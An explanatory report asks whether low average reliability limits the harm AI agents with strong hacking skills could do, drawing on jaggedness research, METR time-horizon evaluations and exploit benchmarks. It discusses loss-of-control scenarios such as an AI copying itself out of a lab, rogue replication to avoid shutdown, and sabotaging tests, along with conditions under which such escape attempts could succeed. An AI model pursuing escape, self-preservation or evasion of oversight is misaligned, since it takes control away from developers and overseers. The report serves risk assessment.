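# Unreliable AI agents with dangerous skills: does low average reliability limit harm?

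## What are unreliable agents and jagged capabilities?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools such as a browser or a terminal. Agents built on the strongest models of 2026 do some difficult work very well and fail at many tasks that look easier. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, it can find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them without human help. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, did far worse at ordinary paid work. Human judges accepted its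 results on 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which include floor plans, ring designs and animated advertisements.

People disagree about whether an agent's average success rate is any guide to its risk. Some find the second result reassuring because they think an agent that fails at most ordinary tasks is unlikely to do great harm. Others reply that a serious attack may need only a few skills, and that an agent can be excellent at those while failing at nearly everything else.

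The contrast does involve two different, though related, models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected industry partners and open source developers. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the public, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

### Capability, reliability and averages

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does the tasks it can do. A small programming test in *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) shows the difference. Claude Fable 5.1 was given 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Assuming three runs per task, three of the five failures were on the one task it never solved, which it may lack the ability to do. The other two were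 failures of reliability, because they were on tasks it solved in other runs.

Average reliability here means an agent's overall success score on a broad mix of tasks. The freelance figure above is one such score. It comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 projects in 23 categories of work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* defines success as a result that a reasonable client would accept in place of the professional's own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has used more lenient scoring. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on the organisation's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best averaged 65%. That score is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, so an agent can earn many of the points without finishing anything to a usable standard. In *How good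 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of those two, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

Scores like these merge capability and reliability. A failed project may be one that the agent can never do, or one that it would have managed on another day. They also merge the tasks with one another, which matters more for the question of harm. Suppose that two agents each attempt the same ten tasks many times, with these success rates:

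| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Book a business trip | 90% | 10% |
| Reconcile a month's expenses | 90% | 10% |
| Draw a floor plan | 90% | 10% |
| Edit a short advertisement | 90% | 10% |
| Draw up a staff rota | 90% | 10% |
| Translate a program into another language | 10% | 90% |
| Speed up a slow database | 10% | 90% |
| Find a security flaw in a browser | 10% | 90% |
| Write a working attack on that flaw | 10% | 90% |
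| Break into a practice network | 10% | 90% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** |

An office manager would hire Agent A and a criminal would want Agent B, but the average doesn't help either of them choose. An average can hide weaknesses as easily as strengths. Researchers at the software company Salesforce complain that average scores on hard benchmarks obscure how badly models can do on simpler problems that everyone regards as solved.

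### The jagged frontier

A profile like Agent B's is usually called "jagged", a term that comes from an experiment on management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, September 2023) reported a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), and some had GPT-4 and a brief introduction to writing prompts.

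In one assignment, consultants developed a new product and planned its launch, which called for ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that, compared with consultants without AI, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Here, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to it. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and the consultants tended to trust it.

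Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the limit of what AI can do as an irregular frontier, where two tasks that seem similarly difficult can lie on opposite sides. Their evidence for tasks beyond the frontier was a single case, which involved people working with a chatbot rather than agents working alone. Models have since improved well beyond GPT-4, which the study used, but the description still applies because new examples have kept appearing with later models.

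Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who co-wrote the study, did much to spread the idea. NAB Amplify reproduces his image of AI's ability as an invisible wall around a centre, with harder tasks further out. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem equally far from the centre, but only one is inside the wall. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used a similar term, "jagged intelligence", for models that solved complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. According to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that the phrase might have come from there.

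### Jagged by human standards

As quoted in The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), Karpathy complained that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, in both cases "by human standards". The comparison with humans is essential because people are uneven too; a good surgeon may be a hopeless cook. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), by Morris, Altman and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, therefore uses the pattern of strengths and weaknesses across a human population as its baseline. A model counts as smooth if it is good and bad at the same things as people, and jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from theirs.

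They measure this with a jaggedness index. For each task, they convert the model's result x into a z-score, z = (x − μ) / σ, where μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's results vary. They cap extreme values so that no single result dominates the index. The index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all the tasks. It is zero for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

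The worked example from Morris and colleagues uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human expert average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. The mean of the two is 0.49, which by itself would suggest a system slightly better than a typical person at both. The index is 1.50. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues present them only to illustrate the method. The index, like the average, can also hide differences between agents. If people found all ten tasks in the table above equally hard, Agents A and B would have the same index as well as the same average, and only their task-by-task results would distinguish them.

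People use what they know of humans to guess at abilities they have not seen in an AI agent. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that one kind of skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but that this does not hold for AI. An employer who watches a new recruit fail to fill in a web form can sensibly conclude that the recruit could not break into a bank's network. The same conclusion about an agent may be wrong. The time a job takes a person is also a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on its freelance projects did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. Models finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music.

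In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Mollick grants that calculators are just as lopsided and never needed a new word, but answers that current models also perform a wide range of tasks for which nobody specifically trained them. People often discover where a general-purpose model's abilities stop only by trying it, whereas a calculator's owner already knows its limits. It is uncertain how long this unevenness will last. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, expects it to persist, partly because developers can check success at some tasks much more easily than at others.

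### Flaws, attacks and repeated attempts

Most of the evidence on dangerous skills comes from computer security, where a vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's code on another person's machine. Anthropic defines a zero-day vulnerability as one that the software's developers did not previously know about.

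Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that Anthropic's testers worried most about its ability to turn them into the components of an attack and assemble those into a complete one. An attacker with that ability does not need zero-days, because publicly known flaws stay open until users install the fixes, which takes time. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Anthropic's researchers used flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned about them in training.

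When an agent attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. In the Rails test, again assuming three runs per task, Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once and 18 or 19 of them every time. The gap between the two measures is small there because the model rarely failed, but it can be very large for an agent that succeeds only occasionally.

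*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) argues that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof that others can check easily, and that worst-case performance matters more when one failure can be catastrophic. For example, a company that lets an agent pay its invoices needs every payment to be right, while someone who asks an agent for an exploit needs only one version that works and can throw away the rest.

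### Three routes to harm

The effect of an agent's failures also depends on how the harm comes about. In misuse, a person directs the agent towards a harmful end, such as building an exploit to steal company records. That person can make up for a lot of unreliability by choosing the target, discarding bad attempts and doing by hand whatever the agent cannot do. Coey has a simple economic model of such a partnership, in which a job succeeds only if all its parts succeed. Output is therefore the product of the scores on each part, and if a human can take over any part, the score for that part is the higher of the human's and the agent's. Coey was thinking of businesses, but the same arithmetic applies to criminals. An agent's weaknesses then matter little, provided that its partner is competent where it is not and can divide up the work without much effort.

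In an accident, the agent causes damage that no one intended while doing a legitimate task. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a hospital's backups. Poor reliability offers no protection against accidents, because the failure itself causes the damage, and skill can make the damage worse. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem" for superhuman ability in a narrow domain without the common sense to operate safely.

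The remaining route is an agent that pursues a harmful aim that neither its developers nor its users gave it, such as keeping itself running against their instructions. Researchers often call this loss of control. Such an agent could not count on a willing human partner to cover for its weaknesses, so the argument that unreliability limits harm is most plausible here. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may be too specialized to carry out a long plan across several domains, and that it arguably poses a lower risk of escaping control than one with more even capabilities. They offer this as a hypothesis and call for empirical work to test it. These cases are also hard to tell apart from accidents in practice. If an agent breaks into a computer outside its assignment, the computer's owner sees the same intrusion whether the agent misread its instructions or was pursuing its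 own aim.

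## Why might low reliability limit the harm an agent can do?

People who think unreliable agents can do only limited harm have four main arguments. An agent has many chances to make a mistake during a long plan. Some plans can be attempted only once. People tend to keep unreliable agents away from important systems. And an agent whose failures are random may not be pursuing any aim. Each argument has its own assumptions, and no argument applies equally to misuse, accidents and loss of control.

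### Errors that compound

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail at most long tasks. Suppose a plan has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the plan. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would then complete a 32-step plan only about 19% of the time. One that gets 99% right would complete a 100-step plan about 37% of the time, and it would need to get 99.3% right to have an even chance.

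The formula holds only if the agent cannot repair its mistakes. If it notices and fixes a share r of them before they do damage, the chance that a step ruins the plan falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). If the 95% agent fixes four out of five mistakes, that chance falls from 5% to 1%, and the agent completes the 32-step plan about 72% of the time instead of 19%.

Agents have become better at adapting to their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, read a sample of failed runs. They judged that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 agent at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled in "messier" environments, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

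Kwa and colleagues also introduced the measure on which much of this debate relies. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, showed that METR's results fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for every minute a human would spend on the task. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of T succeeds on a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so T can be called the agent's half-life.

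This is the p^n rule without the need to decide what counts as a step. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. Its 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, its 90% horizon a seventh and its 99% horizon a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than nine minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a slightly steeper fall than the half-life model predicts.

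Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to be better at it, since their success rate was about 50% on 90-minute tasks and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give about 6%.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible curve. It gives the chance of success as 2^(−(t/T)^k), where t is the length of the task, T is the agent's horizon, and a k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as the agent's horizon, the half-life model gives a 6% chance of success, and a k of 0.6 gives about 20%. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, the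 half-life model gives 93%, and a k of 0.6 gives 84%. Agents would be better at very long tasks than the half-life model implies, and worse at short ones. Ord adds that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, because another curve that fits the data about equally well gives a horizon twenty times longer.

Even the revised model may not describe what happens during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and the rest are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. The average success rate on half-hour tasks is then 73%. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, success would drop to 8% on four-hour tasks, but the average is 36% because the agent still does well on the easy ones. The failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026)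 proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish a failure rate that falls during a task from a mix of easy and hard tasks, and that researchers need repeated runs of the same task to do so. For five frontier models in METR's older dataset, repeated runs are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate during a task, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Either failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or the time a person needs is only a loose guide to how difficult the task is for an AI.

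The runs also show that an agent's failures are far from independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do. If a plan consisted only of tasks that GPT-5 always solved, multiplying average success rates would badly underestimate the plan's chance of success.

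Compounding errors are still an obstacle to long plans, especially where feedback is poor, because they lower the chance that any given attempt will succeed. But if failed attempts have no consequences, an agent with a 19% chance of success per attempt needs about five attempts on average. The argument therefore works only if there is also some reason to expect few attempts.

### Plans that allow one attempt

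A visible failure can prevent further attempts. A fraudster who sets off a bank's alarm may lose the account, and an AI system that tries to copy itself out of a laboratory may lose its internet connection when the staff notice. In such cases the agent cannot try again, so if it usually fails on the first attempt, it will probably never succeed.

How much protection low reliability gives depends on how many failures end the agent's opportunity to try again. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the share of failures that end the opportunity. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or loses its chance, its overall probability of success is p / (p + d(1 − p)). For an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts, this probability stays at 10% if every failure ends the opportunity, but rises to 18% if half of them do and 53% if one in ten does. Low reliability therefore gives good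 protection only if defenders notice nearly every failure and act to prevent further attempts.

METR made a version of this argument in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It expected that an agent facing active opposition, such as law enforcement or fraud prevention teams, would need to be much more reliable at much more complex operations than agents then were. The same evaluation gives an idea of how much a limit of one attempt per task reduces what an agent can do. METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This was about ten hours, compared with two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR did not think anyone could build an agent that came close to ten hours with one attempt per task.

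A careful human with only one chance to carry out a plan can wait until it is ready, but agents may be bad at judging when that is, and so could easily waste their only chance. In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe testing 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asking them how confident they were. On one of the two benchmarks, most models did no better than chance at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

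The argument is weaker when the planner can practise. Failures on a private copy of the target alert nobody, and the planner may have fixed the plan's weak points before the real attempt. The argument is also weaker when there are many similar targets, because a criminal who loses one can move on to the next. It applies best when an agent is trying to escape its own developer, because the developer can watch every copy of the agent and restrict them all after catching one.

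### Access that people withhold

If people give authority only to agents that have proved dependable, unreliable agents will mostly make their mistakes on tasks where little is at stake. For example, an agent with no authority over a power station cannot wreck it by mistake.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will suddenly transform the economy, have done the most to develop the idea behind this argument. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" sets out the barriers between what AI can do and its effects on the economy. Rabanser and colleagues place unreliability at the stage where companies turn a model into a product, before the human and organisational obstacles. They found that across 18 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially but reliability improved only modestly. Most models gave inconsistent results when they repeated a task,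 with consistency scores from 30% to 75%. They think an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that.

The claim that low reliability limits harm is an inference from work on the slow adoption of AI. It has some support in practice. OpenAI assured METR that it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical internal safety or evaluation work, and that the model performed no security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR did not check these assurances independently.

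Other deployers may be less careful. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that deployers consider minimum reliability standards for agents before putting them into service, much as aviation requires certification. This suggests that such standards are not yet routine. They also say that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability and judges agents by their average success rate. A company could therefore give an agent wide access because its average is good, and discover only later that it sometimes performs badly. Competition adds to the pressure to rely on agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because their rivals do or because they trust it too much.

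Withholding access from unreliable agents does even less to prevent deliberate misuse. A criminal can run an agent on a private computer without anyone's permission, and has no reason to require 99.9% reliability if they can discard bad attempts. An agent that is good at breaking into computers may also be able to take access that the owners would never have given it.

### Failures without a purpose

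The remaining argument is about the kind of mistakes agents make. Much of the worry about loss of control concerns an agent that pursues the wrong goal persistently and competently. If agents mostly fail by acting inconsistently, that danger seems more remote.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how inconsistent a model's errors are, using the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question 30 times and the right answer is A. If the model answers B every time, its error is all bias. If its answers vary between B, C and D, much of the error is variance. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when a model always errs in the same way, to 1,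 when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

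The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer half were more incoherent than the shorter half, although their accuracy was about the same. Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective sooner than the ability to pursue it steadily.

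They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a wrong goal. In their blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Several critics replied on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI risk. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM objects that the measure of incoherence is a ratio, so a model that almost never goes wrong counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, which is not reassuring. RobertM also argues that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that tests on such models can reveal little about superintelligent ones.

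The researchers conceded part of this. In the comments on RobertM's post, one of them called the term "coherence" confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They revised their blog post to clarify that the measure does not cover how often a model errs or how consistent its successful attempts are. They stood by their main finding about length. One of them argued that random errors would still be a much better problem to have, because an unintended goal would then be less likely to persist across copies of a model or over time.

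*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about length. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

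The most serious gap for judging harm concerns successful attempts. An agent that fails in twenty different ways may still do the same dangerous thing whenever it succeeds. The tasks also had known right answers, so they could not reveal a hidden or open-ended goal. The study gives a modest reason to expect that agents like those of 2025 would have struggled to carry out long plans of their own, but it also predicts accidents. It notes that actions in the real world are often irreversible. That makes it harder for an agent to recover and finish a plan, but it also makes the damage from its mistakes harder to undo. When a person misuses an agent, the person supplies the purpose, and random failures hinder that person less than consistent ones because the next attempt may work.

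### How evaluators have used the argument

Some official safety assessments infer low risk from what a model cannot do. METR sets out every step of this reasoning in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considers two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster. The other is "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of humans and avoids being shut down.

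METR measured a 50% horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes. The 80% horizon was about half an hour. METR then projected the trend in OpenAI's models six months ahead, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and got a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable ways of making the projection gave an upper limit below 20 hours. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either development, but it gave no figure for the horizon at which the danger would begin.

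Reliability was central to that judgement. Agents at the projected level would still fail more than 20% of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert AI for a new board game. METR also argued that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities, because models that solved hour-long programming problems could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It thought the model's "generally low reliability" also made it much less likely to have sabotaged the tests. But METR said it had not assessed misuse, so its conclusion did not cover people using the model to attack others.

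The margin did not last long. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This does not refute METR's forecast, which was for OpenAI's models rather than Anthropic's, but it leaves little room for reassurance. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so such a test cannot show that a model is safely below 20 hours.

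METR has continued to argue from inability, though with different evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

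METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields. It cited its own evaluation results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated such a field. The review's summary gives no limit in hours. Evidence that a model lacks an ability the feared outcome requires is a better argument than average performance, but a new model can overturn it at any time.

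The argument also requires positive evidence that the ability is missing. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall case as "weakly plausible". They say the rating is low mainly because the tests were artificial or incomplete, and that few tests showed that an ability was absent. The two available studies on autonomous replication gave conflicting results. The review covers only systems up to mid-2025.

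### When the limit would hold

The four arguments do not stand or fall together. Withheld access can prevent an accident even if the agent has unlimited attempts, whereas compounding errors offer little protection unless attempts are scarce. Low reliability is most likely to limit harm under these conditions:

- The plan is long, the agent cannot repair most of its mistakes, and no competent person is there to do it.
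- Nearly every failure alerts someone who can prevent further attempts, including attempts by other copies of the agent or on other targets. The agent also has no way to practise unobserved.
- The agent needs access that it cannot take for itself. The people who could grant it know how unreliable the agent is, and they refuse even when their competitors do not.
- Where the fear is loss of control, the agent's aims are as inconsistent as its mistakes, including in the runs where it succeeds.
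- The agent is unreliable at the particular skills that the plan requires, which a low average over other kinds of work does not establish.

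## How uneven are the abilities of current agents?

The strongest agents of 2026 fail at most of the freelance projects that researchers give them, but they can write working exploits for hundreds of known flaws in widely used software. Percentages from the two kinds of test are hard to compare because nobody has matched their difficulty, so it is more informative to follow the same models across both.

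### Ordinary work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real jobs, which freelancers on Upwork supplied along with their own finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and Scale Labs has three evaluators compare its result with the professional's. They decide by majority whether the agent's work passes, and they give no partial credit.

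The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark launched in October 2025. Scores later rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 8.3% with Claude Opus 4.8. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark together, both publish this figure, though The Decoder reported 16.1%.

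Human judging is slow and expensive, and Scale Labs' leaderboard has no scores for models released after the summer. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

Scale Labs classified the failures of earlier agents and found that 46% involved poor work, some of it childlike, and 36% involved missing or unfinished parts. In 15%, the work was inconsistent. For example, the design of a house changed from one view to the next. The same agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data, so their abilities were uneven within freelance work too.

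Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers newer models. Its 122 long professional tasks come from 55 sub-industries, and all have results that evaluators can verify. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. These scores are much higher than any on the Remote Labor Index, but the tasks are different, so the scores do not measure how well the same models would do on freelance projects.

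OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how well coding agents do the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

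The kind of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A manager who knew only the overall rate would misjudge how much to trust the agents with either job.

### Writing exploits

Anthropic's experiment with the Firefox browser produced the sharpest contrast between two models. After Claude Opus 4.6 found a number of flaws in Firefox, Anthropic asked it to exploit them. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target computer. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

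Carlini and colleagues later turned the experiment into a benchmark for Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts and gained partial control of the program in 29 more. The attempts covered 50 kinds of crash, with five tries at each, so the 181 exploits do not correspond to 181 separate flaws. The test left out the sandbox, which normally confines a web page's code. The conditions for Opus 4.6 were less controlled, so the exact ratio between the models is uncertain. But such differences are unlikely to explain the jump from Opus 4.6's 2 successes to 181.

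*ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley, tests agents on V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge, with V8's own sandbox switched on. It uses 41 flaws that V8's developers have since fixed and scores how far an agent gets, from reaching the flawed code to running any code it chooses. As Cheng and colleagues describe, software checks each of 16 intermediate abilities. Over two versions of the test, with three attempts at each, Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it when run with the same software, but one did on two flaws with its developer's proprietary software.

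*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a secret only unauthorised code can reach. AI judges check that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

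Wang and colleagues ran the main test with standard defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. These defences include the V8 sandbox and the random placement of programs in memory, which makes memory locations harder for an attacker to predict.

| Model | Successes with defences off | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
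| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Defences stopped most of the exploits, but the gap between the models remained. Exploiting software takes several skills, and the models' overall ranking does not hold for all of them. GPT-5.5 had fewer successes than Mythos Preview in total but more against the Linux kernel, 22 to 12 with defences off and 8 to 3 with them on. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel flaws the hardest part of the benchmark.

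The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level. The institute notes that even expert challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many computers.

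Newer models have done better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which would be about 380 of the 898 flaws. The model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model in cybersecurity.

Models may have seen old flaws during training, so OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% and Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributes part of the gap to a limit on the number of turns, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, because some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

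*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that Irregular, a security company, carried out with OpenAI. The hardest suite uses current software and hardware, and the testers neither plant a flaw nor point to one. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but the models' results did not follow that order. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite", and Astra did not succeed in attacking fully hardened targets.

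Irregular also found that Astra, the newer model, was hardly better than Sol at evasion. On the shorter exercises, average success at evasion was 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra, while average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. An attacker who needs to stay hidden would therefore gain much less from Astra than the exploit scores suggest.

### The same models on both kinds of test

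GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.6 at freelance work but far better at writing exploits. It scored 6.3% on freelance work, compared with 4.2% for Opus 4.6, a difference of five completed projects. On ExploitGym, it exploited 120 flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Someone who tracked only the freelance score would have seen little reason to worry about the newer model.

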